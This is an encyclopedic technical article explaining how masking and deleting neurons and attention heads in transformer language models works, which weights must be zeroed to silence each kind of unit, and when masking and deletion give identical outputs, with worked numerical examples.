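# Masking and deleting neurons and attention heads in transformers

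## What does it mean to mask or delete part of a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network and the standard design for large language models. Its weights are numbers set during training and stored in matrices. These matrices contain many small units that compute in parallel, each of which is either a neuron or an attention head. Researchers sometimes remove units from a trained model, either by masking or by deletion. Masking multiplies a unit's weights or output by zero and leaves every matrix the same shape. Deletion cuts the unit's rows and columns out of the matrices, so the model has fewer weights.

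### A token's path through one layer

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each. In Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in October 2026, $d$ is 6,656 (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). Each token's vector is the starting value of its residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of that first vector and everything the layers have added so far.

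Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention heads go first and bring in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. If $r$ is the stream as it enters the layer, then

$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(r)), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(r')).$$

Norm is a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a steady range. Many current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm. It divides each entry by the root mean square of all $d$ entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain $g_i$:

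$$x_i = \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j^2}}\; g_i .$$

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, then divides by the standard deviation. In both cases, the heads and neurons take $x$, a rescaled copy of the stream, as input, and the stream itself is not rescaled.

*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives this order of parts for models in the style of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The original 2017 transformer instead normalised after the addition, so it rescaled the stream itself (Xiao and Zhu, *Introduction to Transformers*, 2023). The recent models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keep several vectors per token in the stream instead of one, and mix them with learned weights. Each layer still receives a single vector of $d$ numbers, so the wider stream does not change the design inside the layer.

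### Attention heads

A head looks at the current token $t$ and the tokens before it, decides how much weight each one gets, and passes on a weighted average. Head $h$ has a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix, each with $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns. It computes

$$q_t = W_Q^h x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K^h x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V^h x_s,$$

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad z_t^h = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s .$$

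The query of token $t$ and the key of token $s$ give a score, the exponentials turn the scores into weights $\alpha_{ts}$ that add up to one, and $z_t^h$ is the head's result. (Most models also encode word order somewhere in this calculation, which does not change the sizes of the matrices.)

The result has only $d_h$ numbers, and the stream has $d$. The output projection $W_O$ closes the gap. Textbooks usually stack the results of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiply it by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can just as well split $W_O$ into one block of columns per head, and then

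$$\mathrm{Attn}_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, z_t^h .$$

The heads of a layer therefore run independently and their contributions add up. Taking a head out removes one term from this sum.

In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. A model with $H$ query heads then has only $G$ key-value heads, and head $h$ uses the pair $W_K^{g(h)}$, $W_V^{g(h)}$ that belongs to its group $g(h)$. With $G = H$ this is ordinary multi-head attention, and with $G = 1$ all query heads share a single pair. The purpose is to reduce memory traffic. To generate each token, a model has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and fewer key-value heads mean less to load. Most modern language models use grouped queries, according to *HydraHead*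 (2026). Muse Glimmer has 32 query heads and only 2 key-value heads in each layer, so removing one query head leaves fifteen others that still depend on the same keys and values.

### Neurons

The plain MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function $\varphi$ between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\varphi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} .$$

In the 2017 transformer, $\varphi$ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_{\text{in}}$ has $d_{\text{ff}}$ rows, one for each neuron, and $W_{\text{out}}$ has $d_{\text{ff}}$ columns. Neuron $i$ multiplies the input by row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, adds its bias, and applies $\varphi$ to get a single number, its activation $a_i$. It then adds column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by $a_i$, to the stream. The neurons' contributions are summed, like those of the attention heads: $\mathrm{MLP}(x)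 = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i a_i\, W_{\text{out}}[:,i]$, where $[:,i]$ stands for column $i$.

Newer models mostly have a gated MLP, with three matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\varphi(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x)\big].$$

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now computes two numbers from the input, passes one through $\varphi$, and multiplies the result by the other to get its activation. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several such designs against plain ones with the same number of weights and found that they predicted missing text better, but had no explanation for the improvement. The SwiGLU variant, in which $\varphi(u)$ is $u$ times the sigmoid of $u$, is now common. The Llama-style models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) use it and have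 no biases in their linear layers.

A neuron in a gated MLP consists of one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Rows and columns swap in papers that write the token's vector as a row instead of a column, as Shazeer does.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| $r$, $x$ | Residual stream of a token; its normalised copy | 6,656 numbers each |
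| $d$ | Width of the residual stream | 6,656 |
| $d_{\text{ff}}$ | Neurons per layer | 19,968 |
| $H$, $G$ | Query heads and key-value heads per layer | 32 and 2 |
| $d_h$ | Width of one head | 128 |
| $W_Q^h$, $W_K^{g(h)}$, $W_V^{g(h)}$ | Query, key and value weights of head $h$ | 128 × 6,656 each |
| $W_O^h$ | Head $h$'s slice of the output projection | 6,656 × 128 |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ | Incoming weights of the neurons | 19,968 × 6,656 each |
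| $W_{\text{down}}$ | Outgoing weights of the neurons | 6,656 × 19,968 |

Attention heads are much larger than neurons. Muse Glimmer has about a million neurons and 1,664 query heads across its 52 layers. Each neuron has about 20,000 weights. Counting only its query weights and its slice of the output projection, each query head has 1.7 million, about 85 times as many.

Some models have a mixture of experts in place of the single MLP. An expert is a separate block of neurons, usually an MLP of its own, and a small matrix, the router, scores all experts for each token. As *RouterInterp* (2026) describes the standard form, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_e(x)$, only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run (call this set $\mathcal{T}$), and the layer adds up their outputs:

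$$y = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{T}} \pi_e(x)\,\mathrm{MLP}_e(x).$$

The model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has 128 such experts per layer, plus one shared expert. For each token, it runs 8 of the 128 and uses 12 billion of its 102 billion weights. A neuron inside an expert works like any other neuron, except that it has no effect on tokens that the router sends to other experts.

### Masking and deletion in a small example

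Since heads and neurons both enter the layer as terms of a sum, one formula covers the removal of either. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write the output of an attention layer or MLP as

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\, f_k(X),$$

where $f_k(X)$ is what unit $k$ contributes for the input $X$ and $m_k$ is its mask. With $m_k = 1$ the unit works as before, and with $m_k = 0$ its contribution is gone.

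A plain MLP with three neurons, a stream of width two, ReLU and no biases shows what happens to the matrices. Let

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three activations are 3, 2 and 2, and the output is $(9, 4)$. Neuron 2 accounts for $2 \times (2, -1) = (4, -2)$ of that. To mask neuron 2, set its row and its column to zero:

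$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations become 3, 0 and 2, and the output is $(5, 6)$. One could also leave the weights alone and multiply the second activation by zero each time the model runs, with the same result. Either way the computer still stores twelve numbers and still multiplies by all of them. To delete neuron 2, cut the row and the column out:

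$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two remaining activations are 3 and 2, and the output is still $(5, 6)$, but the layer now stores only eight numbers. It still has two inputs and two outputs, so the residual stream keeps its width and the other layers need no changes. Deleting a head works the same way, except that it removes a block of $d_h$ rows from the query weights and a block of $d_h$ columns from the output projection. It also removes the head's key and value rows if no other head uses them.

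Both operations are structured when they take out whole units. Unstructured pruning instead zeroes single weights wherever they seem least useful. In the toy layer one might zero the $-1$ in $W_{\text{in}}$ and the 2 and the upper 1 in the last two columns of $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

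Three weights are gone, but every neuron still has an incoming and an outgoing connection, so no neuron's row and column can be cut. Scattered zeros therefore do not produce a smaller dense matrix, however many there are, unless they happen to empty a whole unit.

### Origins and uses

Researchers were pruning neural networks decades before the transformer, but the removal of whole attention heads goes back to two papers from May 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave each head a mask of 0 or 1 and switched heads off one at a time in a trained English-to-French translation model. The model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had 96 heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, for only 8 of them, and in half of those cases the score went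 up. Although most heads could be removed individually, far fewer could be removed together. The translation model could lose about 20% of all its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a language model from 2018, could lose about 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training an English-to-Russian model with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. The heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, were removed last. That is a much larger share of heads than Michel and colleagues removed, but the two results are hard to compare. In this experiment, Voita and colleagues pruned only the encoder and kept training its weights during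 pruning, so the remaining heads could adapt.

Both papers asked what individual heads contribute, and answering that question is still one of the three main uses of removal. In such an experiment, called an ablation, researchers replace a unit's output with zero, or with some other fixed or sampled value, and record what changes. A second use is to reduce the compute needed to run a model. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), for instance, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues cut up to about 35% of the neurons from language models for mathematics and programming. The third use is to remove a capability that the developers do not want the model to have. Siam and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Pochinkov and Schoots zeroed the parameters of selected neurons to weaken a targeted skill.

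### One word for two operations

Papers use "pruned", "removed" and "deleted" for both masking and deletion. In *SNP*, Shim, Yun and Choi note that researchers implement structured pruning either by masking or by what they call real "pruning". Michel and colleagues had already distinguished "actually pruning the heads" from "just masking" when they measured speed. Many titles and abstracts do not make the distinction. Siam and colleagues mean deletion, because they slice rows out of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and columns out of $W_{\text{down}}$. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses "prune" to mean masking half of the eligible heads. Other methods mask first and then delete. Huang and colleagues learn the masks with all the original weights frozen, then prune the units whose mask has reached zero. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) chooses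 heads by masking blocks of the output projection, then prunes the matching query, key and value weights.

A reported drop in parameters does not show whether part of a model was deleted or only masked. To find out, a reader has to check the methods section or compare the matrix shapes before and after. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (Ameen and Vadera, 2026) reports a percentage of parameters for the units it prunes, but explains that this is an estimate of how many weights no longer have any effect. The paper calls its operation "functional zeroing", and the stored model stays the same size.

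## Which weights must be zeroed to silence a neuron or head?

A unit is silent if it adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever the input. The toy example above zeroed both the incoming and the outgoing weights of a neuron, but zeroing the outgoing weights is enough for both neurons and heads. If only the incoming weights are zeroed, the unit may go silent, add the same vector at every token, or keep responding to the text in a simpler way, depending on the biases and the activation function.

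### Neurons in a plain MLP

Neuron $i$ adds the vector $a_i\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i]$ to the stream, where

$$a_i = \varphi(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

Here $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_i$ is the neuron's bias. If the column $W_{\text{out}}[:,i]$ is zero, its product with the neuron's activation is always zero, whatever the bias $b_i$ or activation function $\varphi$. The output bias $b_{\text{out}}$ is unchanged because it belongs to the whole layer.

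Zeroing the row $w_i$ removes the neuron's dependence on the input but leaves the bias. The activation is then $\varphi(b_i)$ at every token, and the neuron adds the constant vector $\varphi(b_i)\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i]$. Take a neuron with ReLU, a bias of 0.5 and outgoing weights $(2, -1)$. With its incoming weights at zero, it adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5) \times (2, -1) = (1, -0.5)$$

at every token of every text. With a bias of $-0.5$ the same neuron would be silent. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it would not be: GELU maps $-0.5$ to about $-0.15$, and the neuron would add roughly $(-0.31, 0.15)$.

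This situation also arises by accident. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, prune single weights from small networks that stand in for models of chemical processes. Sometimes a neuron loses all its incoming weights this way and still puts out a constant. Before they remove such a neuron, they add its constant to the biases of the next layer. In a transformer's MLP, the same correction would be

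$$b_{\text{out}}' = b_{\text{out}} + \varphi(b_i)\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i].$$

The correction keeps the network's output unchanged, so it preserves the leftover constant. Zeroing the outgoing column without changing $b_{\text{out}}$ silences the neuron.

Zeroing the bias along with the incoming weights makes the activation $\varphi(0)$. This silences a neuron that uses ReLU, GELU or SiLU (the function inside SwiGLU), because all three map 0 to 0. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) gives the same two conditions for image networks, that the activation function returns zero for a zero input and that the biases are zero. The sigmoid function fails the first condition because it maps 0 to 0.5. With its incoming weights and bias at zero, a sigmoid neuron with outgoing weights $(2, -1)$ would still add $(1, -0.5)$ at every token.

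Llama-style models have no biases to zero, but many other models do. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, list biases in OPT, Pythia and RoBERTa but not in Galactica. They zero a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias together, which avoids having to decide which of them must be zeroed. The linear layers of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, also have biases, according to NVIDIA's *gpt oss* documentation.

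Software can also create a bias that the original model did not have. LayerNorm usually ends by adding a learned vector $\beta$ to the normalised input. TransformerLens, a library for studying how language models work internally, can move that vector into the layer that follows. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documentation, the library creates new biases to hold it if the layer has none. For neuron $i$, the new bias includes $w_i \cdot \beta$. In the original model, zeroing $w_i$ removes this term along with the rest of the neuron's input. After the conversion, the term is part of a separate bias, so zeroing $w_i$ no longer removes it. Models with RMSNorm do not have this problem because they have no $\beta$ to move.

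### Neurons in a gated MLP

Without biases, the activation of a gated neuron is

$$a_i = \varphi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are its rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Zeroing $u_i$ makes the second factor zero. Zeroing $g_i$ makes the first factor $\varphi(0)$, which is zero for SwiGLU. Zeroing the neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$ removes its contribution directly. In a Llama-style model, any one of the three is therefore enough.

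The original gated linear unit has a sigmoid gate. Zeroing its gate weights fixes the gate at $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the activation becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(u_i \cdot x)$. The neuron still responds to the input, but only linearly.

Biases cause a similar problem in every gated design. The activation with biases is

$$a_i = \varphi(g_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{gate}})\,(u_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{up}}).$$

If only the gate weights $g_i$ are zero, the first factor is always $\varphi(b_i^{\text{gate}})$. With SiLU and a gate bias of 1, that factor is 0.73, so the neuron outputs 73% of its up value at every token. If only the up weights $u_i$ are zero, the second factor is always $b_i^{\text{up}}$, and the neuron acts as an ungated neuron scaled by that number. In both cases the output still varies with the text, whereas zeroing a plain neuron's input weights would leave a constant. Zeroing both the up weights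 and the up bias silences the neuron, as does zeroing both the gate weights and the gate bias, provided that $\varphi(0) = 0$.

In gpt-oss even the up weights and up bias together are not enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions in a footnote that the models' version of SwiGLU is unconventional and includes a residual connection. The code in LLM Compressor's *gpt oss* documentation and in EasyDeL, two open-source toolkits, gives the formula. If $g$ and $u$ now stand for the neuron's gate and up values, biases included, then apart from limits on very large values

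$$a_i = (u + 1)\; g\,\sigma(1.702\,g),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Because of the added 1, setting $u$ to zero leaves $g\,\sigma(1.702\,g)$, a working neuron that depends on the gate alone. Zeroing the gate weights and gate bias does silence it, and so does zeroing its outgoing column. The models are mixtures of experts, so this affects a neuron in one expert only. The neuron with the same number in another expert has its own weights.

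### Queries and keys of an attention head

Head $h$ adds $W_O^h z_t^h$ to the residual stream at token $t$. Setting $W_O^h$, the head's slice of the output projection, to zero therefore silences the head regardless of its queries, keys and values. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) switch off heads this way in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*.

The query and key weights are a poor choice, because they only determine how a head divides its attention. If $W_Q^h$ is zero and there is no query bias, every query is the zero vector and every score is $0 \cdot k_s = 0$. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses this on purpose. It recommends starting training with the query weights at zero, so that all scores begin at exactly zero in models of any width. The softmax then gives all visible tokens the same weight,

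$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{e^0}{\sum_{u \le t} e^0} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad z_t^h = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} v_s .$$

Suppose a head of width one attends to three tokens with values 6, 0 and 3. If it normally gives the first token 90% of its attention and the others 5% each, its output is 5.55. Setting the query weights to zero makes the attention equal across tokens, so the output becomes the plain average, 3. The head no longer favors any token, but it still adds an average of the tokens' values to the residual stream. At the first token, the output doesn't change, because the only available token always gets a weight of 1.

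*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) switches off attention heads with a method called Undifferentiated Attention, which multiplies their query, key, value and output weights by a very small number $\epsilon$. Scaling the query and key weights shrinks the attention scores by a factor of $\epsilon^2$, which makes the attention nearly uniform. Scaling the value and output weights also shrinks the head's contribution by $\epsilon^2$, so with $\epsilon = 0.001$ only a millionth of it is left. The method is named for its effect on the attention weights, but the head goes nearly silent because its value and output weights shrink. If the value bias is not scaled, its contribution shrinks only by $\epsilon$.

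**Query and key biases.** If the model has biases, zeroing the query weights and zeroing the key weights have different effects. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, work out what each bias does. The score between tokens $t$ and $s$ is

$$(W_Q^h x_t + b_Q)\cdot(W_K^h x_s + b_K),$$

and the softmax ignores any amount that it finds in all of token $t$'s scores. Everything that involves $b_K$ is such an amount, because it does not depend on $s$. The key bias therefore cancels, and zeroing the key weights alone gives uniform attention. Zeroing the query weights alone leaves the scores $b_Q \cdot W_K^h x_s$. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) describes this term as attention based only on the content of the keys: each token of a text scores the tokens before it in the same way, regardless of what the token itself is. For uniform attention one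 has to zero the query bias as well.

Namazifar and colleagues also tested this on trained models. They replaced biases throughout RoBERTa-large with random numbers between $-5$ and 5 and measured its accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment. With random key biases, accuracy stayed at 96.4%. It fell to 70.1% with random query biases and to 49.1% with random value biases.

The proof does not cover rotary position embeddings, which gpt-oss and many other current models use. These rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, usually after the bias is added. A leftover key bias then points in a different direction at each position, so it no longer cancels, and the head attends more to some distances than others. Zeroing the bias too makes the attention uniform again, because a zero vector stays zero when rotated.

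**Additive biases.** Some models add a number to each score after the dot product. *FlashBias* (2025) gives the general form, $\mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_h} + b)$, and cites the image model Swin Transformer, where $b$ depends on the distance between two parts of the picture. Zeroing the queries or keys leaves $b$ in place. If $b$ lowers the score by 1 for each token of distance, the three tokens in the example get weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the head's result is about 2.5 instead of 3. The pattern in Swin Transformer is at least fixed, but *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) proposes heads that compute an additional score for each token from the token's own vector. With zero queries, such a head would still weight tokens by their content.

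**Attention sinks.** In gpt-oss, each head has a learned number $\theta_h$ that adds a term $e^{\theta_h}$ to the denominator of the softmax, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes. It works like an additional token, or sink, that can absorb attention. The sink has no value vector of its own, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), and the model discards its share without scaling up the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains. With zero queries and keys, each visible token gets a weight of

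$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{1}{t + e^{\theta_h}} .$$

For $\theta_h = 0$ and three tokens, each token gets a weight of a quarter, and the example head's result is 2.25. The effect of the sink fades as the number of visible tokens grows, but in every second layer of gpt-oss a head sees at most 128 tokens. A very large $\theta_h$ silences the head by making all the weights on real tokens practically zero. Changing the scores in ordinary attention cannot do this, because the weights always sum to one and attention can only move from one token to another.

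### Values of an attention head

Zeroing the value weights silences a head if there is no value bias. With a value bias $b_V$, every token has the same value vector, and the average of identical vectors is that vector:

$$z_t^h = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, b_V = b_V .$$

The head then adds the constant $W_O^h b_V$ at every token. If the head has a width of one, a value bias of 0.5 and an output slice of $(2, -1)$, it adds $(1, -0.5)$, like the ReLU neuron above. Zeroing $b_V$ as well removes the constant.

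In a model with attention sinks, the attention weights on real tokens sum to less than one. The queries and keys still determine the sink's share of the attention, so the head's leftover output varies with the text. The example head adds $(0.6, -0.3)$ where the sink takes 40% of the attention and $(0.9, -0.45)$ where it takes 10%.

The value bias can also defeat the otherwise safe method of zeroing the output slice. Since the bias only adds a constant, TransformerLens can move the value biases of all heads into the output bias of the layer:

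$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_{h} W_O^h b_V^h .$$

The conversion does not change the model's output. But if a researcher zeroes $W_O^h$ afterward, the term $W_O^h b_V^h$ remains in $b_O'$, where it can no longer be identified as part of head $h$. Zeroing $W_O^h$ before the conversion avoids this. Otherwise the researcher has to compute the term from the original weights and subtract it from $b_O'$.

### Heads that share keys and values

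Under grouped-query attention, zeroing a key or value head affects every query head in its group. In Muse Glimmer, zeroing one value head silences 16 query heads. In gpt-oss, which has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, zeroing one value head and its bias silences 8.

Zeroing a shared key head makes the attention of every head in the group uniform. Since these heads also share their values, they all compute the same average $\bar v_t$. Their separate contributions collapse into

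$$\sum_{h \in \text{group}} W_O^h\, z_t^h = \Big(\sum_{h \in \text{group}} W_O^h\Big)\,\bar v_t ,$$

so that Muse Glimmer's 16 heads would act as one head with a combined output slice. (In gpt-oss, each head has its own sink parameter, so the results would differ by a scale factor.)

To silence one query head and leave the rest of its group intact, one therefore has to zero the head's output slice and keep the shared key and value weights. For this reason, Ameen and Vadera count only the query and output weights of a masked query head in grouped-query models, and estimate its size as $2\,d\,d_h$ weights. In models where each head has its own keys and values, they estimate $4\,d\,d_h$.

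### Editing weights and masking at run time

When Ameen and Vadera mask units at run time, they put the mask on the head's result $z_t^h$, just before the output projection, and on the neuron's activation after the nonlinear function. At these points a mask $m$ has the same effect as scaling the outgoing weights:

$$W_O^h\,(m\,z_t^h) = (m\,W_O^h)\,z_t^h, \qquad (m\,a_i)\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i] = a_i\,(m\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i]).$$

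Any mask that is the same for all inputs, including one between 0 and 1, can be made permanent by multiplying the outgoing weights by it. Scaling the incoming weights by the same value often has a different effect. Halving the input of a SiLU neuron from 1 to 0.5 lowers its activation from 0.73 to 0.31, while halving its output would give 0.37. ReLU is an exception, since halving its input also halves its output.

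The position of the mask matters for the same reasons as the choice of weights. A mask applied before the nonlinear function $\varphi$ sets the neuron's activation to $\varphi(0)$. A mask applied to attention scores redistributes attention without silencing the head.

**What the saved file contains.** A weight edit is saved with the model, so any program that loads the file runs the edited version. A run-time mask exists only in the program that applies it. The file still holds all the original weights, so the unit works again when the file is loaded without the mask. This makes masks convenient for experiments, but they can't keep a removed capability from someone who has the file. Even an edit can leave much of a unit in the file. For example, zeroing a head's output slice silences the head but leaves its query, key and value weights unchanged.

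A weight edit applies to every token of every text until someone restores the old weights, whereas a run-time mask can be turned on or off for each text. Ameen and Vadera use masks to choose which units to prune. They run the model twice on the same batch of text, with and without a mask on one candidate unit, and record the difference in the loss (the model's prediction error). This lets them test each unit without rewriting any weights.

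Some interventions are possible only at run time. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares two ways of ablating a head. The simpler one sets the head's output to zero, which also changes where later heads attend, because it changes the queries and keys that later layers compute. The other records all attention weights from a run of the intact model, then reuses them in a second run with the head ablated, so that later heads attend to the same tokens as before. No fixed set of model weights could do this, since the recorded attention is different for each text. The two methods gave similar results in this study.

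**What training can learn.** Finding the units to remove by training requires a quantity that training can adjust. For a layer output $y = \sum_k m_k f_k(X)$, the effect of a small change in the mask on the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot f_k(X),$$

summed over all tokens. A training algorithm can use this gradient to adjust one number per unit, while the unit's weights stay frozen. A mask that can only be 0 or 1 does not allow small steps, so methods of this kind usually let it take values in between during training and add a penalty that pushes it towards zero.

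Learned masks can depend on the input too. *Heads of Security* trains gates that make language models more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in their input. Each gate's value depends on the head and on which input channels the attending and attended tokens come from, so the same head can attend freely to some text and barely at all to other text. The gates act on the attention scores before the softmax. If a gate lowers all of a head's scores by the same amount, including the sink's, the softmax cancels the change. If it lowers only the scores of real tokens, attention moves to the sink and the head's output shrinks.

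*Structured sparsification of hyperelastic physics-augmented neural networks* (2026) turns learned masks into weight edits in small networks that model elastic materials. After training with gates and a penalty, it merges the gates into the weights and removes the unused neurons. It then retrains the smaller network without the penalty, because the penalty may have shrunk the remaining weights too far. The paper also notes that a parameter of the form $\max(w, 0)$ can be exactly zero, while one of the form $e^w$ is always positive. A gate that ends at 0.001 leaves its unit slightly active, so removing the unit requires choosing a threshold.

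### What to zero and what remains

In the table, "nothing" means that the unit is silent. Unless a row mentions position biases or sinks, it applies to attention without them. The table also applies only if no software has moved biases between layers. Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights silences it in every design above, though later training may restore some zeroed weights more easily than others.

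| Unit | What to zero | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neuron | Outgoing weights | Nothing |
| Plain neuron | Incoming weights only | The constant $\varphi(b_i)\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i]$ |
| Plain neuron | Incoming weights and bias | Nothing if $\varphi(0)=0$ (ReLU, GELU, SiLU); a constant with sigmoid |
| Gated neuron | Down weights | Nothing |
| Gated neuron without biases | Up weights | Nothing |
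| Gated neuron without biases | Gate weights | Nothing if $\varphi(0)=0$; half the up value with a sigmoid gate |
| Gated neuron with biases | Gate weights only | The up value times $\varphi(b_i^{\text{gate}})$ |
| Gated neuron with biases | Up weights only | An ungated neuron, scaled by $b_i^{\text{up}}$ |
| gpt-oss neuron | Up weights and up bias | An ungated neuron |
| Head | Its slice of the output projection | Nothing |
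| Head | Query weights and query bias | The average of the visible tokens' values |
| Head | Key weights and key bias | The same average, for every head that shares the keys |
| Head with additive position biases | Queries or keys, with their biases | An average weighted by position |
| Head with a sink | Queries or keys, with their biases | A scaled-down average |
| Head | Value weights only | The constant $W_O^h b_V$, for every head that shares the values |
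| Head | Value weights and value bias | Nothing, for every head that shares the values |
| Neuron or head | Its activation or result, at run time | Nothing while the mask is on; all weights stay in the file |

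## Does a masked model compute the same thing as one with the unit deleted?

If a mask sets the entire output of a neuron or attention head to zero, the masked model gives the same output for every text as a model with that unit deleted, apart from rounding errors. The outputs can differ when the remaining parts of the model depend on how many units there are or on what the removed ones compute. This happens with dimensions of the residual stream, heads that share a normalisation step, and experts.

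### Dropping a term that is zero

Let $S$ be the set of neurons that stay in a plain MLP. If the outgoing weights of all other neurons are zero, the output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i] + \sum_{i \notin S} a_i \cdot 0 .$$

Deletion leaves out the last sum, which is zero anyway. It does not change the other terms, because each activation $a_i$ depends only on the input $x$ and on neuron $i$'s own weights. The function $\varphi$ works on one number at a time, so the number of other neurons makes no difference. The same is true for gated neurons.

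The same argument works in matrix form. Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, place the masks on the diagonal of a matrix between the two weight matrices. With column vectors and no biases, that is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,\varphi(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

A zero at position $i$ of the mask's diagonal zeroes the activation that row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ produces, so column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ contributes nothing to the product. Deleting that row and column therefore leaves the product unchanged.

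The attention heads' contributions add up to $\sum_h W_O^h z_t^h$. Each head computes its softmax over tokens separately, so removing one head leaves every other $z_t^h$ unchanged. Under grouped-query attention, this holds only if each remaining query head still uses its own group's keys and values after the deletion.

If a layer gives the same output for the same input whether its units are masked or deleted, the masked and deleted models give every next token the same probability. The two models are identical up to the first layer with a removed unit. That layer adds the same vector to the residual stream in both, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on to the last layer.

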